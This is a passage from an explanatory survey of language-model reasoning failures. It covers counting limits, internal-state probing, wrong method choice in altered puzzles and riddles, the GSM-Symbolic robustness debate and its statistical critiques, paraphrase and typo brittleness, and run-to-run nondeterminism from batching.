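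Models also miscount objects in pictures. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro could reliably count up to about 150 dots, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, could reliably count only up to six. When Qwen had to tag each object it counted, for every 100 objects it missed 47, added about 11 duplicate tags and put 45 tags where there was nothing. Its stated total still matched its number of tags 95% of the time, so, as in the misread loop, the final step was consistent with the earlier mistakes.

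Dai and Fan suspect that counting measures an ability that long tasks also need. Among 24 models, those with a higher counting capacity could generally complete longer tasks, even after allowing for general ability. But Dai and Fan have not shown that a model must count well to do long tasks, or that counting well is enough.

### What happens inside the network

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a simple formula to estimate something, such as a count, from these states. A successful estimate shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the states and see whether the model's answer changes.

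Dai and Fan did both with six models whose internal states can be inspected. Their formula recovered the exact count from the early layers 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, but it was less accurate by the last layer. For rows longer than a model could count, the early-layer estimate still rose with the true number, though more slowly, while the last-layer estimate fell.

They then replaced the states of the last eight to twelve letters with states from a row of a different length. GPT-OSS-20B continued exactly from the other row's count in 10 of 13 trials, and two other models did so in just under half. This is good evidence that these models store the running count in the letters' states and that their answers depend on it.

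A similar replacement affected the object-swapping task in Gemma 4 26B. The model's answers about the objects' locations shifted towards the answers for a different series of swaps, although it could still correctly report the last swap in its own text. A model can therefore read an instruction correctly and still lose track of its result. When the model could write out its reasoning, it went back over the swaps and recovered in 38 of 39 cases.

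Two other studies also find that counting errors arise between the internal count and the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes the problem as a routing failure. According to Dai and Fan's summary, it found that a late part of the network overwrites a nearly exact count. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found that the internal count is poorly aligned with the output stage, which turns the final state into token probabilities. It also describes a small repair to that stage.

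However, a lost connection cannot be the whole explanation. For rows beyond a model's capacity, Dai and Fan found no layer from which they could read the exact count, so the model may not have had one. In a separate test with mixed symbols, their formula came within one of the correct number more often than the models gave exactly the correct answer. An approximate internal count would naturally produce near misses, but no one has shown that it causes the off-by-one errors in code or transcripts.

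An early version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* compared the internal states to a limited number of fingers and concluded that counting and complex problem-solving compete for the same resource. Their later experiments gave weaker support for this. In each of the two models they tested, only one type of additional task reduced the count more than the control tasks did.

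*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes three ways a model might retrieve a bound value. Suppose a model is given the text "Ann has the pear, Ben has the plum and Cara has the fig" and must answer what Ben has. It might use Ben's position and retrieve the fruit from the second pair. It might search for the pair that contains the name "Ben". Or it might use a direct pointer to the word "plum", which works only if that word appears in the text.

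If a model relied mainly on position, a small error in locating the second pair would give it Ann's pear or Cara's fig. That would explain why a mixed-up value so often belongs to a neighbour, and make binding errors and off-by-one errors two forms of the same mistake. This is still a conjecture, because the counting experiments examined the internals of a few open models on artificial tasks, and the studies of code and transcripts examined only what the models wrote.

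## Choosing the wrong method

A model can carry out every step correctly and still fail because its method does not fit the problem, as happened when the model averaged the clinic's two recovery rates.

Making change shows how this happens. Suppose a cashier wants to pay out 6 in as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A common method is to keep taking the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount left. The cashier takes a 4 and then two 1s. That makes three coins, but two 3s would have been enough.

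Programmers call this a greedy method because it takes the best immediate option at each step without revising earlier choices. It always gives the fewest coins with euro or US coins, so it seems reliable in everyday use. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, however, starting with the 4 can leave a remainder that requires more coins than necessary.

A method that works for any set of coins finds the smallest number for each amount in turn. Let F(n) be the fewest coins that make n, with F(0) = 0. The last coin must be a 1, a 3 or a 4, so

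F(n) = 1 + the smallest of F(n − 1), F(n − 3) and F(n − 4)

leaving out any coin larger than n. For 6, the three values are F(5) = 2, F(3) = 1 and F(2) = 2. The smallest is 1, so F(6) = 2.

| Amount | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, largest first | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest possible | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

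The two methods give different answers for only two of the first ten amounts, and differ by only one coin each time. Someone who tried the greedy method on 5, 7 and 8 would find no errors. Adding up the coins would not reveal the error at 6 either, since 4 + 1 + 1 does make 6.

### Why a model might pick the wrong method

Researchers have proposed several causes. A model might recognise a familiar problem too early and repeat that problem's solution without accounting for a changed condition. A surface cue, such as a short distance, might trigger a shortcut even in a question the model has never seen. Or training might have rewarded the usual method so often that the model returns to it even after reading the conditions correctly.

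People also stick to familiar methods. In a classic psychology experiment, participants kept using a complicated way of measuring out water with jugs when a simpler one was available. Psychologists call this a mental set, and *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) applies the idea to language models.

Different evidence would support each cause. If a model has mistaken the question for a famous one, its wrong answer should be the answer to the famous question, and it should do better when the same problem is presented with a different story. If a cue is responsible, errors should become rarer as the cue weakens. If training is responsible, a model should do worse after the training than before it on problems where the usual method fails. The causes can also combine, since a model learns both famous puzzles and shortcuts through training.

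### Famous puzzles made easy

To test whether a model is relying on a remembered method, researchers change a condition of a well-known puzzle so that the method no longer applies, whereas it would still apply to a variant.

Malek, Ge and colleagues did this with 97 well-known puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025). In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

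The chameleons cannot all become one colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two groups either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two groups would both be empty and their difference would be zero. That is possible only if the difference between those two groups started as a multiple of three, and the starting differences here are 2, 2 and 4.

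Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. This makes the puzzle trivial, because the 15 purple chameleons can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and all turn maroon. o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it never described the pairing. Instead, it went through the original proof and found that the proof no longer ruled the outcome out.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also rewrote the easy version with a different story, for example with football fans instead of chameleons. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of these puzzles each model got right.

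| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model tested did better with the new story, so resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of the errors. It may not have caused all of them, since o1 still got 41% of the retold puzzles wrong. But a new story does not always hide the original. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that stronger models sometimes recognised classic probability problems in disguise. It also reports that several models still gave the classic answer, "switch", to a problem altered so that the right choice was not to switch.

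A remembered solution is not always the only thing wrong with an answer. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and found that models often repeated solutions that no longer applied. They also had an automatic grader examine the individual steps of five small models. It classed roughly a quarter to a third of the steps as faulty, so many of these chains were not sound calculations by the wrong method. (The grader agreed with human graders only 71% of the time.)

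The models in both of those 2025 studies now have successors. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

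The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from treating a plain question as a trick question. Asking a plain question in the form of a riddle seems fair, because 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%).

Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the models were recalling familiar solutions. However, none of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the result does not show how current reasoning models perform when they use it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy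 also fell much less than the other models' between the original and altered riddles.

### Cues that point the wrong way

In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Their training data presumably contained no famous version of this question, so memorization is unlikely to explain the error.

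In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the short distance was responsible. They measured how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

The models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both trips, though it was weaker for the car wash. A model that had worked out that the car must be at the car wash would choose "drive" at every distance, but six of the seven did not switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B always chose driving, but its preference also varied with distance, and it was right because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

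A model can also get such questions right by always choosing the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 took account of the condition almost every time it applied, but in 18% of its answers to the edited questions, it acted as though the condition still applied. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 92% and 31%. Those for human raters were 96% and 10%, but they somewhat overstate human performance because the raters' own ratings helped decide which questions to include.

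In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that could not work, such as one for a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invited a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, identifying the problem and declining to give a plan 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and in another 21.7% of cases it noticed the problem but went ahead anyway. The models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers. Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had failed, so these figures do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

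The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a better prompt solves the problem. Wu and colleagues found that short additional instructions greatly reduced the failures. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models, and only one of the 12 combinations made a model better at telling when the condition applied. The difference may come from the tests. Every request in Wu and colleagues' set has something wrong with it, so a prompt that makes a model more likely to treat any request as flawed will raise its score. With paired questions, the model also loses points when it treats a sound request as flawed.

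Irrelevant details can change the probability a model assigns to its answer, even when the answer stays correct. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) introduces 155 sets of physics problems. Each set contains four versions of a problem that differ in one detail, and a computer algebra program confirmed that the detail could not affect the answer. For example, one problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, which is ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 joules, and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to this answer was almost two-thirds lower at 80 square metres than at 10.

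Mishra and colleagues counted a model as sensitive to a set of problems if changing the detail cut the probability of the right answer by at least 39%. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to 50% of the sets, and Llama-3.1-8B to 23%. The largest effects came from misleading numbers close to the answer. Mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 newton metres in a problem whose right answer was 6.928 newton metres cut the probability of that answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

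They then switched off four of Qwen's attention heads, which are parts of the network that pass information between tokens. On 20 strongly affected sets, this cancelled the drop, whereas random changes of the same size barely altered it. The same approach had no reliable effect in Llama or a third model. The experiment shows that an irrelevant number can influence a small model's calculations, but not that the model switched to a wrong method, because it mainly measured the probability of the right answer rather than the number of wrong answers.

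### Whether training favours the usual method

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, compared reasoning models with related models, or settings of the same model, that answer without long reasoning. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 altered puzzles. One of them is based on the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which a population grows as each pair breeds. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the population should never grow. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual sequence.

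Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the altered puzzles from 68% to 37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73% to 53%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models generally did better on their easy puzzles, but they tested only one model both with and without reasoning. On the easy versions of the 64 puzzles that also had retold versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% and its reasoning counterpart 36%.

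With reasoning on, the early part of Qwen3-32B's chain of thought reflected the altered puzzles' conditions correctly 96% of the time, compared with 84% with reasoning off. The model must often have interpreted a condition correctly at first and later stopped applying it.

Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after about 2,000 tokens. Its accuracy on altered competition problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%.

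These results fit the idea that training favours the usual method, but they do not separate the effect of training from other causes. The Qwen3-32B comparison used one model in two settings, so it shows the effect of long reasoning and not of training alone. Jang and colleagues could not identify which part of the training was responsible. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, one on problems where the usual method always works and the other on a mixture that includes exceptions, then compare them on altered puzzles.

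### Wrong algorithms in code

A program can fail because its algorithm, the step-by-step method it follows, is wrong or because the programmer made a mistake in writing it out. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used programming contests to compare these errors in models and people. Olympiad medallists reviewed 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings.

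o3-mini made 34 more errors of algorithm logic than the humans and 25 fewer errors of implementation logic. Since every submission had failed, these counts compare the kinds of error and not how often each side failed. o3-mini also had no way to run its programs, and 45 more of its submissions than of the humans' failed on the examples given in the problem itself. A model that could run those examples might have noticed that its algorithm was wrong and tried another.

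These results are dated, because the companies behind the leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested have since released newer ones. None of the tested models solved any of the hardest problems without tools. No similar count of algorithm and implementation errors seems to exist for current models.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. The best models tested solved all 80 problems in Python, including some that need classic algorithms, so they could both choose a suitable method and implement it. The same problems were then set in five obscure, deliberately awkward programming languages. The highest score in any of them was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4.

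In two of these languages, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, between 35% and 60% of GPT-5.4's failed programs ran without crashing but printed the wrong output. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid that the computer can read in different directions.

Sharma and Chopra's own inspection suggests that in these cases GPT-5.4 had usually recognised what kind of algorithm the problem needed but made a mistake in translating it, such as using the memory cell next to the right one or sending the program the wrong way across the grid. They nevertheless write that the model implemented the wrong algorithm. The mistakes are more like the off-by-one errors in traced code than the cashier's choice of coins. Wrong output alone doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong algorithm. Someone has to read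 the program or test it on inputs where the possible algorithms give different answers, as the coin methods do for 6 but not for 5, 7 or 8.

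## Small changes to a question

A variant changes only the names, numbers or wording of a question. Unlike an altered puzzle, it is solved by the same method as the original, so anyone who can solve the original should be able to solve the variant.

A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls, which leaves 6 × 12 − 50 = 22. In one variant of this question, a florist puts 15 tulips in each of 7 vases and sells 64, which leaves 41. Both questions need a multiplication and then a subtraction. If a model gets the baker's question right and the florist's wrong, it may have made an arithmetic error with the larger numbers or misread the new story. It may also have recognised the baker's question from its training data without ever having learned the method.

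Researchers can make many such variants from a template, which replaces the names and numbers with blanks and adds rules to keep the question sensible (the baker can't sell more rolls than there are). They can also ask another language model to paraphrase the question, or use a program to add typos and stray spaces.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Imagine a model that answers five questions, each in three wordings.

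| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Any change of wording turns one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, so the average stays the same and doesn't show the effect of the wording. Only 40% of the questions get a right answer in every wording, though each gets a right answer in at least one.

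Romanou and colleagues' measure of brittleness detects this even though the model's accuracy stayed the same. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so the overall variance here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance within questions 1 and 2 is zero. Within each of the other three it is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.222, so the average over all five is 0.133. The model's brittleness is therefore 0.133 / 0.24, or 56%.

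### GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

The best-known test of this kind uses problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. The problems are public, so models may have been trained on them. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 variants of each, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, from small open ones, which anyone can download, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

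Most of the models did worse on the variants than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also differed between sets of variants, with a gap of more than 12 percentage points between Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran two experiments that went beyond simple variants. In the first, they made the questions longer. For example, they added a second price reduction and then a discount on large bills to a question about the price of a phone call. In the second, they added a statement that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

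The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Original questions | Variants | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were probably not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data. The paper became widely known, and people still cite it in arguments about models two years newer.

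Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main comparison on 20 of the open models. Only eight showed a statistically significant difference between the original questions and the variants. Even that count is not corrected for multiple testing, and about one of the 20 tests would come out significant by chance.

They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. After they accounted for the size of the numbers, the difference was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

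The eight models did not all fail for the same reason. Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples before each question and checked whether the gap between originals and variants remained. Phi-2's gap disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the calculation, so its problem was probably arithmetic. Gemma 2B's disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests a binding problem. Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer when it had to follow an unfamiliar format. Reliance on learned patterns was the best explanation they found for only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. These diagnoses are guesses based on behaviour, since nobody examined the models' internal states. All 20 models are also small and old.

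### Why 5,000 questions are not 5,000 pieces of evidence

The statistical dispute is about how much information the variants contain. Suppose a model misunderstands the phrase "half as many again". It will probably fail all 50 variants of a template that uses the phrase, but those 50 failures reveal a single weakness. Someone who counted them as independent results would be far too confident about how the model would do on new kinds of question.

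A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that a set of variants is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of questions, m is the number of variants per template, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same template. If ρ is 0, the 5,000 variants give as much information as 5,000 independent questions. If ρ is 1, a model gets either all or none of a template's variants right, and the variants give only as much information as 100 independent questions. If ρ is 0.5, the equivalent number is about 196, and the margin of error around a score of 80% grows from about 1 point to nearly 6.

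The score on the original questions is even less certain, because there are only 100 of them. A score of 80 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 variant scores differed from the original score, but they treated the original score as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. When they allowed for uncertainty in both scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge in an appendix that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they do not adopt them.

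Długosz and colleagues had the individual answers, so they could compare each original question with its own variants. Their statistical model gave every template its own level of difficulty. They estimated the uncertainty by drawing whole templates at random 2,000 times, which kept related questions together.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and with 100 original questions, a true fall of three or four points would be hard to detect in any one model. When Ivanova and colleagues analysed seven models from different families or versions together, they found weak evidence that the models did worse on the variants. So the original paper overstated the strength of its evidence for a fall, but its critics have not shown that there was none.

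None of this rescues the models from the irrelevant statements. All 25 did significantly worse on those questions, by Ivanova and colleagues' own tests.

### Siblings, paraphrases and typos

Other researchers have looked for the same weakness with different questions. One question is how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. If she has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. A model that doesn't count Alice will be off by one.

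*Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported a "dramatic breakdown" on this problem in all the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The later version of the work, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), made a more moderate claim and added reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. These did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of the problem with the same structure and difficulty. Many of the other models scored close to zero, even though they did well on standard tests. Control problems of a similar form ruled out simple trouble with reading the sentences or the numbers as the cause.

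Rewording alone has a smaller effect on averages. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrases from two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, two small Llama models and seven Qwen models. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points. To find changes on individual questions that the average hides, the researchers compared the result for each question's original wording with the most common result across all its wordings. Their "mismatch rate" is the share of questions on which the two differ.

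The highest mismatch rates, just over 23%, came from two very small Qwen models. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on a set of factual questions although its accuracy did not change, as in the five-question table. Some of these mismatches were changes between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4.1's rate was 13.9% on one set of factual questions and 3.1% on GSM8K. Even on GSM8K, it was inconsistent across wordings for 15% of the questions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent, and so were models with reasoning turned on.

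Romanou and colleagues' *Brittlebench*, from March 2026, includes some stronger models. It applied 15 kinds of change to six sets of multiple-choice questions and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open Llama and Qwen models. Typos, stray spaces and similar damage to words lowered GPT-5's average accuracy from 74.0% to 68.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.6% to 75.4%. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's accuracy by five points and Claude's by almost nothing. It slightly raised the scores of most open models, perhaps because another language model had written the paraphrases and tidied up the questions. The largest drops, of around 12%, came from padding a prompt with extra characters such as quotation marks.

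Applying a single kind of change to the questions altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Several of those models had nearly equal scores, so a small shift could reorder them. By Romanou and colleagues' measure, brittleness accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Writing out a chain of thought raised Claude's accuracy but only slightly reduced the loss caused by three of the most damaging changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

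Typos seem to matter less when the model already has a clear answer. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added keyboard errors. When they altered 5% to 10% of the words, the accuracy of six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. One question required dividing 30,000 by 10 twice. Qwen3-14B chose the right answer, 300, after they removed the accents from some of the words, but chose a different answer after they removed more. The probability it gave to 300 changed before its answer did.

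An August 2026 study, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic at five increasing levels of severity, producing 4,473 versions. It tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. The study counted a model as collapsed when its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered questions.

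o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never collapsed under paraphrasing, typos, new formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, and Phi-4-mini at the second level of typos. All four collapsed when the prompt contained strong enough instructions that conflicted with the question.

The models also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem. The three larger models pointed it out only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise calculated an answer. The prompt's instruction to return a number may have discouraged objections. But with the same prompt, all four models objected more than 90% of the time when a question left out necessary information.

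### Whether brittle models reason

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to achieve a novel goal. On their account, a model matches a question to similar ones from its training and reuses their steps. This explains the kiwi error well, because most school problems that mention a few items being different call for subtraction, so a model that reuses familiar steps will subtract. Two quite different models gave the same wrong total, whereas careless mistakes would probably have produced different totals. Some models also kept making such errors after seeing eight worked examples of the same question without the irrelevant statement.

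The longer questions also offer some support. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get between 5% and 8% of additions wrong with numbers of the size used in one GSM-Symbolic template. The phone-call question takes four operations in its standard form and eight with the two extra clauses. If each of the four extra operations failed at that rate, Phi-3.5-mini's score would drop from 82% to between 59% and 67%, but it dropped to 45%. The comparison is rough, because multiplication may be harder than addition, but arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

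However, the pattern-matching account no longer holds up well as a claim about language models in general. o1-preview did no worse with two extra clauses than without them. And if reasoning means taking logical steps towards a novel goal, there is a good case that Claude can reason, because in November 2026 it helped Alpöge find the computer-certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and there was no earlier proof to copy. A defender of the account could reply that Claude recombined known steps and worked with a mathematician. But human proofs also recombine known steps, so the defender would need to say what kind of recombination counts as reasoning.

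Another possibility is that models do reason, but unreliably. The shift-cipher study took this view of GPT-4. If so, errors should be more common with larger numbers and more steps, and less common when a computer does the arithmetic. That is what happened with Phi-2. Unreliable reasoning would also explain why larger models, and models with reasoning switched on, answer paraphrases more consistently.

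Noise also makes the differences between GSM-Symbolic's 50 sets less surprising. If a model had the same 79.1% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 4.1 points. The standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B was lower, at 3.0 points, probably because some templates were consistently easy and others consistently hard. If a model always got some templates right and always got the rest wrong, its score would be the same on every set.

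This account can explain almost any set of errors as "noise" unless it specifies which steps fail and how often. Random slips would not make two models subtract the same five kiwis. They also would not push accuracy on the Alice problem close to zero, because a model that slips at random should still be right some of the time. Failures may also cluster on particular numbers, which would mean they are not random in the ordinary sense.

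Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to any one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but cannot always retrieve it. This is too generous, because a model with a 30% chance of being right on each wording would get at least one of five right 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), however it arrived at its answers. In their test, having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase factual questions before answering mostly made it guess more often. Its share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

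Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the tests. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes an attempt to repeat the irrelevant-statement experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their version of those questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 of the variants. Scores dropped much as they had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each statement was irrelevant and passed only 117. One rejected statement was that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each last season, which a reader might take as a correction. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

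This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop in the new questions, and that current models can ignore a plainly irrelevant statement. It is weaker evidence about the original questions. The checker was a language model, so it may have rejected the statements that language models tend to misuse, which would make the test easier. A second model that did the same check kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%, though the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Some of Mirzadeh and colleagues' published examples are also hard to call ambiguous, such as the one about small kiwis, because a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

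Changing a prompt can also lower a model's score because the scoring program misses some of its answers. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models on several versions of each prompt. On one set of science questions, five models' scores fell from between 71% and 90% to between 10% and 20% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. The scoring program checked only the start of the response and the start of its last line, so it missed answers that appeared elsewhere. Changing the program removed most of the drop.

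They also found that moving the instruction away from the text lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy at sorting news items from 75% to 28%, and that this drop was not caused by a scoring fault. The same change had little effect on the two reasoning tests, so a model can be very sensitive to a prompt's layout for causes other than poor reasoning.

Ivanova and colleagues add that people make mistakes too. They argue that a pupil who forgets to carry a one is still reasoning, so an occasional wrong answer cannot show that a model doesn't reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that if a pupil understood the mathematics, their results would not vary so much when only the names changed. Neither group reports testing pupils on the variants. In the riddle study, people also made mistakes, but in a different pattern from the models.

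A misapplied pattern, a slip and an ambiguous question can all produce the same wrong answer, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Running each variant many times would separate some of them, because a slip should appear in only some runs, whereas a misapplied pattern should cause the same mistake repeatedly.

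## Random slips and repeatable failures

A random slip is an error that a model makes in some but not most runs on the same input, while a repeatable failure is one it makes in most runs.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows repeated runs of several school word problems. In one, the task is to find how many of 57 eggs won't fit on 7 tables that hold 7 eggs each. The answer is 57 − 49 = 8. gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, answered 8 twice and 1 six times. In the six wrong runs, it divided 57 by 7 and gave the remainder, which would be correct only if there were eight tables.

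Another problem depends on 19 × 264, which is 5,016. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got this right in one run out of eight. In the other seven it wrote five different products, ranging from 4,916 to 5,752. This variation affects whether a vote among the runs can help.

### Why one input gives several answers

Sampling makes runs differ, and rounding can make them differ even at temperature zero. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so the token probabilities depend very slightly on the order of the additions.

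*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gave a better explanation for the changing order. People had blamed chips that run many calculations at once and add whichever result arrives first. But when the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, with many calculations running at once, it got exactly the same result every time.

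Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together for efficiency. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up one request's numbers by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum between several cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, and sometimes the answer. The same set of requests would give the same answers again, but a user can't control what other users send.

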